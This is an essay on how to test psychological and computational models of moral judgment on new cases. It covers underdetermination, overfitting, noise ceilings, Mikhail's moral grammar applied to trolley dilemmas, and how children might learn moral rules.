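# Testing models of moral judgment on new cases: how to tell an explanation from a fit

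## Fitting moral judgments and explaining them

A model of moral judgment takes a description of a situation and predicts how people would judge it, such as whether they would call an act wrong or permissible, or how bad they would rate it on a scale from one to seven. Psychologists usually write such models as a handful of rules or as a formula with a few adjustable weights. Computer scientists train neural networks on large collections of human answers, or put moral questions to general-purpose language models. Both groups rely on judgments that people have already given, and the easiest result to report is the share of those judgments that the model reproduces.

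Two models can match every judgment collected so far and still predict different judgments on a new case. They then imply different things about how people think, and the existing judgments can't be used to choose between them. The obvious remedy is to collect judgments on cases that neither model was built on and see which model predicted them. How much this test settles depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones and on which other models would have predicted the same judgments.

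### Eight cases, six judgments

In each vignette (a short written scenario) of an invented study, somebody takes a thing that belongs to someone else, and participants say whether that was acceptable or wrong. The vignettes vary in whether the owner gave permission, whether the taker needed the thing urgently, and whether the taker replaced it afterwards. That makes 2³ = 8 possible cases, and the researchers have asked about six. Participants found the act acceptable in all four cases with permission and wrong in both cases with neither permission nor urgent need. The researchers have not yet asked about the two cases with urgent need but no permission.

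A verdict function assigns a verdict to each of the eight cases. There are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Each judgment rules out half of those remaining, so six judgments leave 2² = 4, all of which fit the data perfectly.

| Taking is acceptable if there is... | Six judged cases | Need, no permission, not replaced | Need, no permission, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| permission | all correct | wrong | wrong |
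| permission, or need | all correct | acceptable | acceptable |
| permission, or need followed by replacement | all correct | wrong | acceptable |
| permission, or need without replacement | all correct | acceptable | wrong |

The rule in the bottom row is silly. Hardly anyone thinks that replacing what one took in an emergency turns an acceptable act into a wrong one. But the rule is consistent with all six judgments, and we reject it only because of a prior opinion about what moral rules look like. That opinion may be sensible, but it doesn't come from the six judgments. Reasonable people could hold any of the other three rules.

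Even asking ten thousand people about the same six cases would leave the same four functions. The number of functions that fit also grows quickly with the number of features. With $k$ yes/no features and $n$ different cases judged, $2^{2^k-n}$ functions fit. Twenty features give over a million possible cases, and after a study of a thousand of them, the number of functions that fit has more than 300,000 digits.

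### What a theory of moral judgment has to do

Linguists met this difficulty with grammar, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it in the moral case comes from them. The encyclopedia entry *Levels of adequacy* summarises Noam Chomsky's three standards for a theory of a language. An observationally adequate theory states which combinations of expressions are grammatical. A descriptively adequate theory describes the system of knowledge behind native speakers' intuitions, and an explanatorily adequate theory also explains how speakers acquire that knowledge.

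John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that moral theory might resemble the study of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail, whose own model analyses trolley cases in terms borrowed from law, turned that suggestion into a research programme. His *Universal moral grammar* (2007) adopts Chomsky's levels of adequacy and says the first step is to identify a class of considered judgments and the principles from which they follow. According to Demont's *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (2013), a descriptively adequate theory needs more than a long, accurate list of people's intuitions. It needs principles that mechanically generate every possible intuition, including those nobody has yet voiced, and that assign each one a structure. To be explanatorily adequate, it must also describe the initial state of a child's moral sense and show how mature intuitions develop from it. Nobody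 can observe that initial state directly, so this part of the work involves a good deal of idealisation.

In the property study, a list of the six verdicts is only observationally adequate. Each of the four rules is a candidate for descriptive adequacy. A theory that was explanatory in Chomsky's sense would also account for how participants came to hold, for instance, the permission-only rule, when the situations they met as children may have fitted the other rules equally well.

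So the third level is about acquisition. Many later writers use "explanatory" more loosely, for a model that captures the principles generating people's judgments instead of merely fitting the judgments. That is close to what Chomsky called descriptive adequacy. The two uses are easy to confuse. A model that states exactly the principles adults use would explain moral judgment in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense if it leaves out how they learned those principles.

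Chomsky's other distinction separates competence from performance. Competence is the knowledge that underlies a person's judgments; performance is what the person does with it on a particular occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. A participant who skims a vignette and misses the word "not" has told the researchers about her reading, and little about her morality. (Recent work on AI systems uses "moral competence" in a different sense, for giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations.)

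People have little access to this knowledge by introspection. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) compare it with catching a baseball: the fielder's brain must compute where to run, but the fielder could not state the principles behind the computation. They call such knowledge operative rather than expressed. Their example from language is Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which no one had produced before. It is grammatical but meaningless, and most speakers do not know what makes it grammatical. If moral knowledge works the same way, asking people for their principles won't recover it. Mikhail therefore asks for intuitions about carefully selected fact patterns, most of them from branches of law, whereas Lawrence Kohlberg's older school studied the justifications people gave. New cases also become the natural place to test a theory, because this kind of competence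 extends to cases a person has never encountered.

When a theory predicts "wrong" and people answer "acceptable", the distinction between competence and performance always lets the theorist attribute the answer to performance and discard it. Rawls wanted moral theory to rest on considered judgments, and he set aside those that people make hesitantly, when frightened, or with something to gain. Demont objects that in Mikhail's scheme the psychologists who select the data also construct the theory, and their beliefs about which judgments reflect competence will shift as the theory grows. Unless they select the data independently of the theory, its predictions will be trivially true, since only the findings it predicts will count as relevant. This objection seems right, but researchers can address it in practice by fixing the grounds for exclusion, such as a failed comprehension question, before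 anyone has seen the new judgments, and then keeping every judgment that remains.

### Overfitting, and whether prediction deserves extra credit

The property study assumed clean answers. Real ones contain accidents: a slip of the finger, an odd reading of an ambiguous sentence, a sample that happened to include several locksmiths. A model with enough adjustable parts can match these accidents along with everything else, and its predictions for new data then get worse. This is overfitting. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober analysed it in 1994 as a problem about drawing curves. Some wildly bending curve will pass through every point in a scatter, but a smoother one that misses most of them by a little will often do better on the next point. They relied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* recounts, on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.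 In its simplest form it reads:

$$\text{estimated predictive accuracy} = \log L - k$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed data at its best-fitting parameter values, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a model with 4 weights reaches a log-likelihood of −210 and a model with 30 weights reaches −195. The larger model fits better, but subtracting $k$ gives scores of −214 for the smaller model and −225 for the larger, so the smaller one should predict better.

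Akaike's estimate applies to new data from the same source as the old. It cannot help choose among the four property rules, which fit noiseless data and have no weights to tune. A model that has not overfitted may still be wrong about urgent need, because having data on too few kinds of case is a different problem from having too flexible a model.

Overfitting bears on an old dispute in the philosophy of science about whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted than from data it accommodated, meaning data it was built to fit. The post *Friedman's "Prediction vs. Explanation"* relays a puzzle from David D. Friedman about this question. One scientist looks at ten experiments, constructs a theory, and correctly predicts the next ten. Another constructs a theory consistent with all twenty. The two theories disagree about the next experiment, and Friedman asks which one we should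 believe.

Philosophers disagree about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than fitting a result already known. Intuition favours prediction, and in the nineteenth century William Whewell agreed, arguing that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impressing the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds, and that these support it, not the date of the proposal. Jarrett Leplin found it hard to see how a theorist's hopes and intentions could affect the standing of the theory. Data that a hypothesis was designed to fit can also be excellent evidence for it. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws a large number of tickets, with replacement, from an urn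 of black and white tickets, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it was chosen to fit them.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that when a theory was devised matters only as evidence of how it was devised. They imagine Penny Predictor, who forms a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, and Annie Accommodator, who has all the data before she starts. If the two propose the same theory, or theories that anyone can score and compare by Akaike's criterion, then knowing which data each had seen adds nothing. But an outsider who does not know which theories they proposed, or how they arrived at them, has reason to worry that Annie fitted the noise, and Penny's success is evidence that Penny did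 not. They hypothesize that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher is consistent with this account. One person watches 99 apparently random coin flips, recites the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person, who predicted all 99 correctly in advance, also predicts heads. Only the second person's prediction gives us a reason to bet on heads. Marc Lange later changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The difference between the two people then nearly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern.

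The reply has some force for models of moral judgment. A reader can inspect a model with three rules and judge whether its maker has fudged it. Nobody can do that with a network of many millions of weights, and the number of weights is a poor guide to how badly the network overfits, so the case for it has to rest mostly on how well it predicts unseen cases. Small models also need testing on unseen cases. A researcher who tries forty irrelevant features at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about two of them to correlate with people's judgments by chance, and a model built from those two will look appealingly simple.

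Judgments collected decades ago can still test a model, as long as nobody used them to build it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who announces as a prediction something she has already observed. They take the sense that she has cheated as a sign that people give prediction extra credit. An honest researcher can make a similar mistake by testing a model on held-out cases, revising it, and testing it on those cases again. After enough rounds, the held-out cases have become part of the data used to fit the model.

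### How new is a new case?

A case that is new only because the model was not fitted to it is a weak test. Most commonly, researchers set aside a random portion of their judgments, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the portion they set aside. This catches overfitting, but it would not distinguish the four rules in the property study, because all four would correctly predict whichever of the six judged cases was held out. Held-out cases come from the same source as the fitted ones, so any regularities in that source, including misleading ones, appear in both.

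A new combination of familiar features is a harder test, because a model can predict the verdict only if it is right about how the features combine. Permission, need and replacement all occur in the fitted cases, but need never occurs without permission. The four rules no longer all predict the same verdict for a new case with need but no permission. Researchers can create such a test from data they already have by holding back every case with a certain combination instead of a random selection.

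A further test uses new kinds of situation, where the features themselves need interpreting. If the thing taken is a place in a queue, or the owner has died, it is unclear whether anything counts as permission. A list of old verdicts doesn't cover such cases, and a rule gives a verdict only when combined with some account of what ownership and consent are. Predicting people's judgments here would be impressive, but failure is harder to interpret, since people may bring in considerations that played no part in the original cases, and the model could still be correct for the domain it was made for.

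An adversarial case is new in a different way, because researchers choose it to distinguish between particular rival models. Of the eight cases, only urgent need with neither permission nor replacement separates "permission, or need" from "permission, or need followed by replacement". If a language model seems to approve of taking whenever the word "permission" appears, a vignette in which the taker asks for permission and the owner refuses will reveal this shortcut, especially when it forms a minimal pair with an otherwise identical vignette in which the owner agrees. An adversarial case can be an ordinary situation, and people may find it very easy to judge.

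Philosophers of science have drawn related distinctions. Alan Musgrave counts a prediction as novel when the best competing theory does not also yield it. Mario Alai requires, among other things, that the new datum be improbable beforehand and qualitatively different from the data the theory was based on. Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. By that measure, a thousand random held-out cases can be a less severe test than one well-chosen pair. But researchers pick adversarial cases because they expect a suspected shortcut to fail there, so the failure rate on those cases does not estimate the failure rate on ordinary ones.

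### The noise ceiling

No model can predict people's answers perfectly when people disagree. If 70 per cent of participants call an act wrong, a model that returns one verdict per case can agree with at most 70 per cent of their answers. Over three cases with majorities of 95, 70 and 60 per cent, the highest possible average agreement is 75 per cent. A model's score means little unless it is compared with this limit, called the noise ceiling.

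When a model predicts the average rating of each vignette, individual differences partly cancel out, so the ceiling on its score rises with the number of participants. Researchers often estimate the reliability $r$ of these averages by splitting the participants at random into two groups, correlating the groups' averages, and correcting for the smaller size of the groups. Even a model that returned the population's true averages would correlate with the observed ones at only about $\sqrt{r}$, so a reliability of 0.81 puts the ceiling at 0.90. Under that ceiling, a model with a correlation of 0.85 captures nearly all the variation it could, but under a ceiling of 0.99 the same correlation leaves a good deal unexplained. A score clearly above the ceiling usually indicates a mistake, such as using test answers to fit the model.

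The ceiling is specific to a set of cases and participants, so a model can reach it on random held-out vignettes and fall far below it on new combinations. Some of the disagreement treated as noise may also come from participants holding different rules. If half hold the permission-only rule and half accept need as well, the average verdict on urgent need falls in the middle and matches neither group's view. Giving the same people the same vignettes a week apart can help separate noise, which appears as changed answers, from stable differences between people, which a theory should explain.

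### Why success is evidence and not proof

Suppose that the researchers now ask about urgent need without permission, where the taker replaced the thing, and people find it acceptable. The permission-only rule has failed. "Permission, or need" has made a correct prediction about a combination that nobody had tested, and so has "permission, or need followed by replacement". Bayes' theorem shows what the result is worth as between two models:

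$$\frac{P(M_1\mid E)}{P(M_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M_1)}{P(E\mid M_2)}$$

If both models gave the observed answer $E$ a probability of 0.9, the last ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however novel the case was. If one gave it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the odds shift ninefold toward the first. Success on new cases therefore supports a model's principles to the extent that other plausible mechanisms would have failed on those cases, and nobody has a complete list of such mechanisms.

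Even people's verdicts on all eight cases would not show whether they are using a rule or a memorised table, because both can give the same verdict for every combination of the three features. Adding a fourth feature, such as whether the owner also needs the thing, might distinguish them, since the rule may extend to the new cases while the table has no entry for them. Evidence other than verdicts might also help, such as how long people take or which mistakes they make under time pressure.

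The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists theories that made impressive novel predictions but later turned out to be false, including Ptolemaic astronomy and key claims in Kepler's early work on the planets. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers in many disciplines conflate explanatory and predictive power, assuming that a model strong in one must be strong in the other. When data are few and noisy, a model of the wrong form can predict better than one of the right form because it has fewer quantities to estimate. So the result of a prediction contest doesn't by itself establish or refute a set of principles.

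Many rule models rely on a researcher to read each vignette and code its features, for example that permission is absent and the need is urgent. This coding takes judgment, so some of a model's success may come from the researcher's own moral intuitions. Using coders who don't know the model's predictions or the participants' answers partly guards against this.

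## The moral grammar model and the trolley cases

Mikhail's moral grammar describes how people get from a written story to the features that the rules apply to, a step that most rule models leave to a researcher. Researchers have tested the grammar mainly on the trolley problem, a family of vignettes in which somebody can save several people from a runaway train or trolley by doing something that kills one person. Most people accept turning the train away from five people and onto a side track where it will kill one. Most reject pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Five people live and one dies in both cases, so people can't just be counting lives. According to *Universal moral grammar*, people are intuitive lawyers with tacit knowledge of two legal rules.

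### From description to verdict

The vignettes contain very little about anyone's state of mind. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) presented website visitors with a version in which a passenger called Denise is on a train whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people on the track ahead cannot get off in time, and one person is on a side track. Denise can turn the train, killing the one, or refrain, letting the five die. The text includes neither her intentions nor a description of the one death as a means or a side effect. Readers have to infer these from the order and causes of the events.

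The model does this with conversion rules, which turn the wording of a case into a structural description, a kind of diagram of acts, effects and intentions. Demont reconstructs the procedure roughly like this:

1. Pick out the relevant descriptions of what the agent does, and put the events in order of time.
2. Work out which events cause which.
3. Label the effects. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
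4. Fill in the intentions. The default is to presume good ones, so the good effect becomes the agent's goal and the bad effect a side effect. Steps that bring about the goal are means.
5. Look for legal wrongs, above all battery, which is touching someone without their express, implied or hypothetical consent. A person can commit battery with a train as well as with a hand.

Two rules then give the verdict. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids deliberately or knowingly causing harmful contact with someone who has not consented. The principle of double effect makes an exception to it. An act that the prohibition would otherwise rule out is permissible if the battery is neither the agent's goal nor a means to it, the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and no better option is available. For an act $a$ with goal $g$, let $P(a,g)$ be the events on the causal path from the act up to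 and including the goal, and let $B(a)$ be the batteries that the agent commits. If there are any, the rules together amount to:

$$a \text{ is permissible} \iff B(a)\cap P(a,g)=\varnothing,\quad \text{good}(a)>\text{harm}(a),\quad \text{no better option}$$

Denise turns the train, it leaves the main track, and the five survive. That is the whole path from her act to her goal. The train's collision with the person on the side track is a battery, but it lies on a separate branch because the five would have been just as safe if the side track had been empty. Five lives outweigh one, and the only alternative is to let the five die. All the conditions hold, so turning the train is permissible.

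In the footbridge case, Frank can shove a large man with a backpack into the train's path. If he does, the train hits the man and stops, and the five survive. Here the push and the collision are both batteries on the path to the goal. The first condition fails, so the shove is impermissible however many people it would save.

The man's death is not a means to Frank's end, because Frank needs only a heavy body on the track and his plan would work just as well if the man survived. The killing is also a side effect in Demont's reconstruction. A rule against intended killing would therefore have trouble accounting for the footbridge case, which is why the model relies so heavily on battery.

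Demont finds it hard to imagine how anyone could verify that a child tacitly grasps the legal definition of battery, including hypothetical consent. Researchers can test the model's verdicts without knowing how people might acquire such rules, provided that everyone agrees on the diagrams. Hardly anyone would draw the diagrams for Denise and Frank differently.

### Separating means from side effects

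These two verdicts are easy to explain. Hauser and colleagues identify at least three distinctions that could each account for them. People might object more to harm used as a means than to harm as a side effect. They might object more to creating a new threat, such as a fall from a bridge, than to redirecting an existing one. Or they might object to direct physical contact. As with the rules in the property study, the original cases can't show which explanation is right.

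Two cases built around a looping side track test whether it matters that a man is used as a means. In one, Ned can switch the train onto a side track that leads back to the main one. A heavy object on the loop would slow the train and give five men time to escape, but that object is a man. In the other, Oscar has the same switch and loop, but the heavy object is not a person, and a man is standing in front of it. Both agents throw a switch to redirect an existing threat, neither touches anyone, and the numbers are the same. Only Ned needs the train to hit the man, so the model forbids his act and permits Oscar's. This prediction was risky because the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had devised the loop in 1985 as a problem for the idea that using someone as a means makes the difference. She thought that turning the trolley was still permissible.

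About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking, took part in the web study between September 2003 and January 2004. Each judged three dilemmas and a control case. To avoid order effects, the researchers compared only judgments of the first dilemma each person saw, which left 2,646 people for Denise and Frank and 2,612 for Ned and Oscar.

| Case | Is the battery a means? | Model's verdict | Participants answering "permissible" |
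|---|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train | no | permissible | 89% |
| Frank shoves the man | yes | impermissible | 11% |
| Ned: the man slows the train | yes | impermissible | 56% |
| Oscar: the object slows the train | no | permissible | 72% |

The 16-point difference between Ned and Oscar is in the predicted direction and far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. It appeared in all sixteen demographic groups that were large enough to test. Neither the contact rule nor the new-threat rule predicts it. But the model classifies Ned's action as impermissible, and most people answered that it was permissible.

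On average, the model's verdicts agree with 73.5 per cent of answers across the four cases. A much cruder rule, which forbids pushing people in front of trains and permits everything else here, agrees with 76.5 per cent, the noise ceiling for any model that returns one verdict per case. A researcher who scored models only by this agreement would therefore prefer the crude rule, although it predicts no difference between Ned and Oscar. That minimal pair is better evidence for double effect than the overall score, but it supports only a tendency to think worse of harm used as a means, not a rule that decides the verdict for most people.

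The two cases also differ in more ways than they seem to. In the published texts, Oscar's driver faints and his train is moving very fast, but Ned's text includes neither detail. Ned's text also calls the man a heavy object, which may itself be off-putting. More seriously, some participants, when asked to explain their answers, objected that a man's body cannot stop a train. Anyone who doubts that it can has a reason, unrelated to means and side effects, to think worse of Ned's plan than of Oscar's.

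The cases weren't new either. The web study reached far more people than earlier ones, but *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) had set out the programme years before, and Hauser and colleagues cite it among the studies that had already presented their dilemmas on paper. Mikhail also co-authored the web study. Agreement across ages, religions and levels of education shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to undergraduates, but not how well the model would predict judgments about a case its author had never considered.

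### Personal force

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) supplied such cases in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They studied what they called personal force, which is present when the force that directly acts on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with a hand or a pole involves personal force. Shooting someone or opening a trap door beneath them doesn't, because the force comes from an explosion or gravity.

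The researchers began with four versions of the footbridge case. Each participant read one version, and each version had between 72 and 160 participants. The agent, Joe, pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or drops him through a trap door using a switch that is either beside him or some distance away. Participants rated how acceptable Joe's action was on a nine-point scale. They also estimated how likely the plan was to turn out as described, worse, or better, so that the researchers could adjust for doubts about whether a person's body would stop a trolley.

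Neither distance nor the choice between hands and pole made a significant difference. But participants rated pushing the man with a pole about 0.4 standard deviations lower than dropping him with the nearby switch. In Mikhail's model, Joe commits a battery as a means in all four versions, so all four are impermissible. The model's two rules give verdicts, not degrees. They are therefore compatible with some forbidden acts seeming worse than others, but they don't predict this difference.

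Another experiment crossed personal force with the means/side-effect distinction. Two of its four cases were versions of the loop. In the other two, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save five people, and a man is in the way. In one, Joe knocks the man off the bridge while running across. In the other, he has to push the man aside to get past. Pushing him got clearly lower ratings than any of the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from one another. Personal force and intention therefore lowered ratings significantly only when they occurred together.

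Mikhail's model predicts the difference between pushing the man and colliding with him if one accepts that the collision is a side effect. But the bridge is narrow, and one could reasonably argue that getting the man out of the way is part of how Joe reaches the switch. The model would then forbid both acts. Because the diagram is open to dispute, whoever draws it should do so before seeing the ratings.

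The two loop cases are more troublesome, because Greene and colleagues found no significant difference where the web study had found 16 points. Adjusting for people's real-world expectations may have removed a difference that had come partly from doubts about Ned's plan, or the experiment may have been too small. Hauser and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 224 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as theirs. Greene and colleagues had 226 in the two loop conditions, but they were split 152 to 74, which makes the comparison less sensitive than an even split would. They also used ratings instead of yes/no answers, so the calculation applies only roughly, but their experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

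Their reanalysis of an older set of 19 dilemmas found a similar pattern. The rating scale ran from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Without personal force, ratings averaged 3.58 for harm as a means and 4.25 for harm as a side effect. With personal force, the averages were 2.92 and 4.53. The gap is much wider with personal force (1.61 points against 0.67), but some gap remains without it.

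Adam Feltz and Joshua May later pooled about a hundred published and unpublished results, from some 24,000 participants, in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (2017). They found that people judge harm as a means more harshly overall than harm as a side effect, but that the difference is small and depends mainly on whether the harm involves personal contact, which usually involves personal force. This fits the interaction that Greene and colleagues reported. It also suggests that anyone who uses the gap between judgments of Denise and Frank to measure double effect will greatly overestimate it.

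| Comparison | Model's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing with hands or with a pole | no difference | no significant difference |
| Trap-door switch nearby or far away | no difference | no significant difference |
| Pushing with a pole or using the nearby switch | no difference | pushing judged worse |
| Pushing a man aside or colliding with him | pushing worse | pushing judged worse |
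| Man or object stops the train on the loop | man worse | man worse in the web study; no significant difference in Greene and colleagues |

To account for the middle row, the model needs another factor. Adding one is legitimate, but it is only a repair after the fact if the sole evidence for it is the result that made it necessary. An earlier study had attributed part of the footbridge effect to physical contact. Greene and colleagues compared contact with personal force directly, then repeated the comparison with a different story, in which someone must remove a passenger from an overloaded speedboat to save five swimmers. Their 91 participants gave average ratings of 2.28 to pushing the passenger by hand, 2.33 to pushing with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that the passenger fell off. Personal force therefore predicted judgments outside the footbridge case, which a factor added only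 to fit that case might not have done.

The boundaries of personal force are still vague. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that the researchers themselves had raised questions such as whether throwing counts as personal force and whether pulling is the same as pushing. If people turn out to judge throwing no more harshly than pressing a switch, someone could restrict personal force to continuous pushing, but that would be a repair until the narrower definition had predicted some other result.

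Mikhail's defenders could argue that Joe commits an additional battery when he pushes the man, beyond the one he commits by putting him in front of the trolley, and that more batteries make an act worse. This repair would keep the explanation in legal terms without giving muscular force a special role. As it stands, it is an excuse, but it would become a hypothesis if its proponents applied it to a case with more batteries and still no personal force, such as a plan that needs one machine to grab the man and another to drop him. If people judged that plan worse than the ordinary trap door, the idea would deserve to be taken seriously.

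### Whether the principles cause the judgments

Even a model that predicted every row of the table might not describe what goes on in people's heads. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has raised this objection against the moral grammar programme. A principle can correctly summarise a pattern of judgments, which makes it external, without helping to produce them, which would make it internal. Galileo's law, for example, describes how stones fall, but the stones contain no representation of it.

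Cushman (2014) takes a similar view of double effect. He considers it well established that the principle describes a consistent pattern in people's judgments. But he reviews several rival theories of the pattern's psychological cause, and most treat it as an accidental by-product of how the mind is built. In one such theory, people see a harm as more intentional when it is a means, and they condemn intentional harm more. This requires a general ability to work out what others intend, but no rule about double effect. Joshua Greene has proposed another, in which an emotional alarm process checks plans for violence, but only along the steps that lead to the goal, so side effects don't trigger it.

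*Universal moral grammar* provides the basis for a reply. Following the vision scientist David Marr, it separates the question of what problem a mind solves from the question of how the brain solves it, and it addresses the first. A theory of that kind can be right without naming any mechanism. This is a fair answer to a critic who wants neural evidence. It is less convincing against Nichols, because the model includes the claim that people tacitly know two legal rules. People who had only the alarm would lack that knowledge even if they gave all the same answers.

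People's explanations of their own judgments don't settle the matter either. Hauser and colleagues asked 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's to explain why. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. They counted each of the other 330 as sufficient if it gave any factual difference between the cases as the reason. Even by this very lenient standard, 70 per cent were insufficient. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling, and others cited the numbers in one case and a ban on killing in the other without noticing the conflict. Forty-one per cent of those who had read moral philosophy gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. For Ned and Oscar, 20 out of 23 usable explanations were insufficient.

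These results count against the view that people consciously reason from principles to verdicts. They don't answer Nichols's objection, since a person with an unconscious rule and a person with an alarm would be equally unable to explain their verdicts.

Martin (2012) notes in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that when theorists claim to have described people's mental operations correctly, they largely infer this from their theory's success with the data and its predictions. The trolley cases give that inference little support because they have ruled out few of the rivals that Cushman reviews.

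A better test would use cases where an internal rule and its rivals predict different judgments. Imagine that the man on the footbridge understands the situation, wants to save the five, and begs Frank to push him because he can't climb the railing himself. His consent means the push is no longer battery, so the model no longer predicts that people will condemn it on that ground. An alarm that responds to violence would still go off. If people's disapproval dropped sharply, that would be some evidence that they represent something like battery and aren't just reacting to the push. It would not be decisive, since people might have learned to overrule the alarm when someone volunteers. Measuring how long they take to answer might help distinguish these explanations.

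### Misfits and performance errors

Defenders of the moral grammar model may appeal to the competence–performance distinction to account for the majority who judged that Ned could throw the switch. Researchers sometimes have good reason to discard judgments. Hauser and colleagues excluded the 2.7 per cent of participants who approved of a choice that led to a death in a control case with a harmless alternative, along with six people who answered a vignette in under four seconds. Neither criterion depends on double effect, so the exclusions don't bias the results towards the model.

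The theorist can't accept the 89 per cent approval of Denise and discount the 56 per cent approval of Ned without identifying something that went wrong in the loop case in particular. *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* (Schwind 2017) explains that Mikhail takes trolley experiments to reveal competence because the participants are disinterested, relaxed and under no time pressure, and because their answers are stable and predictable. Participants judged Ned under the same conditions as Denise, so if those conditions make the 89 per cent evidence of competence, they do the same for the 56 per cent.

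Martin argues that such splits between majority and minority mean either that the model attributes the wrong rules and concepts to people or that it is the wrong kind of model altogether. A defender could avoid both conclusions by saying that people have somewhat different moral grammars, much as they speak different languages, but this would leave little of the claim that the grammar is universal. People disagree over Ned within every group in the web study, so grammars would have to differ even between neighbours with similar upbringings. Schwind acknowledges the dissent but still thinks that the broad agreement on most cases favours the linguistic analogy. That agreement seems to be weaker support than Schwind suggests, because people agree most on Denise and Frank, where several other rules work just as well.

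Martin also counts gender differences against the model, but it can hardly be faulted for failing to explain a difference that changes direction between studies. In the web study, 61 per cent of women and 49 per cent of men found Ned's act permissible. Greene and colleagues found that men were more accepting than women, particularly in cases without personal force, such as the loop.

The web study includes one attempt to test a performance explanation. Only 5.8 per cent of people who judged both Ned and Oscar in a single session gave them different verdicts, which seems to count against the idea that individuals apply double effect. Hauser and colleagues suggested that seeing two nearly identical stories in a row had pushed people into repeating their answer. This is plausible, and if it is right, more people should give different verdicts when enough time passes between the cases. So they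 contacted people who had seen only one of the two cases and asked them about the other an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33 per cent judged Oscar's act permissible and Ned's impermissible.

That is well above 5.8 per cent, but the researchers had contacted only people whose earlier answer fitted the model, either because they had forbidden Ned's act or because they had permitted Oscar's. If these people had forgotten the first case entirely and answered at the same rates as the general sample, 72 per cent of those who had forbidden Ned's act would have permitted Oscar's, and 44 per cent of those who had permitted Oscar's would have forbidden Ned's. The observed 33 per cent is lower than either figure, so it could arise without anyone applying a stable principle to both cases. The study lacked a comparison with people whose first answer went against the model, and who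 could therefore split their verdicts only in the opposite direction. If far fewer of them had done so after 20 weeks, the performance explanation would have passed a real test.

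## Learning a moral rule from a few examples

Very few parents explain to a child what battery is, or when it can be excused as a side effect. If adults know the rules in Mikhail's model, a theory that is explanatory in Chomsky's strict sense has to explain how they came to know them. Nativists, including Mikhail, argue that much of this knowledge is innate. Their main argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children end up knowing more than they could have learned from the examples they meet. It comes from Chomsky's work on grammar.

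The premises are fairly well supported. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, reject the nativist conclusion but accept much of the evidence for it. Recorded conversations suggest that parents rarely teach young children moral rules explicitly, and that when they do, they mostly say things like "no!" and "don't!". Adults seldom say whom or what a rule doesn't cover. Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules, and they can learn one from a single example. Like the researchers in the property study, who had six verdicts and four rules that fitted them, children see examples that fit more than one rule, but they somehow settle on much the same rules as everyone around them.

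So children must rely on something besides the examples. Nativists think it is specifically moral. Shaun Nichols, who raised the objection about internal and external principles, thinks a general ability to learn from statistics is enough. In *Rational rules* (2021), he uses this ability to explain why people think a rule prohibits producing an outcome but not allowing it, and why they expect the next rule they learn to work the same way.

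### The size principle

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the central idea with dice. A friend on the phone has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided one. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce any particular sequence of these rolls, since $(1/6)^{12}$ is about 460 times $(1/10)^{12}$.

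Nichols applies the same reasoning to rules. If a rule $h$ covers $|h|$ cases, and someone draws $n$ examples of violations at random from those cases, then

$$P(\text{examples}\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

provided that the rule covers all the examples. If it doesn't, the probability is zero. Each example therefore counts for more under a rule that covers fewer cases, which is why Nichols calls this the size principle.

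Suppose that a rule against doing harm covers 4 cases in a child's world, such as hitting and biting. A rule against doing or allowing harm covers 8, those 4 and another 4 in which somebody fails to prevent harm. The child hears adults object to three acts, all of them cases of doing harm. These examples have a probability of $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$ under the narrower rule and $(1/8)^3 = 1/512$ under the wider one, so they favour the narrower rule by 8 to 1. A child who began with no preference between the rules should now be about 89 per cent confident in the narrower one. Nobody has told the child that allowing harm is acceptable, but if the wider rule were correct, at least one of the three examples would probably have been a case of allowing harm.

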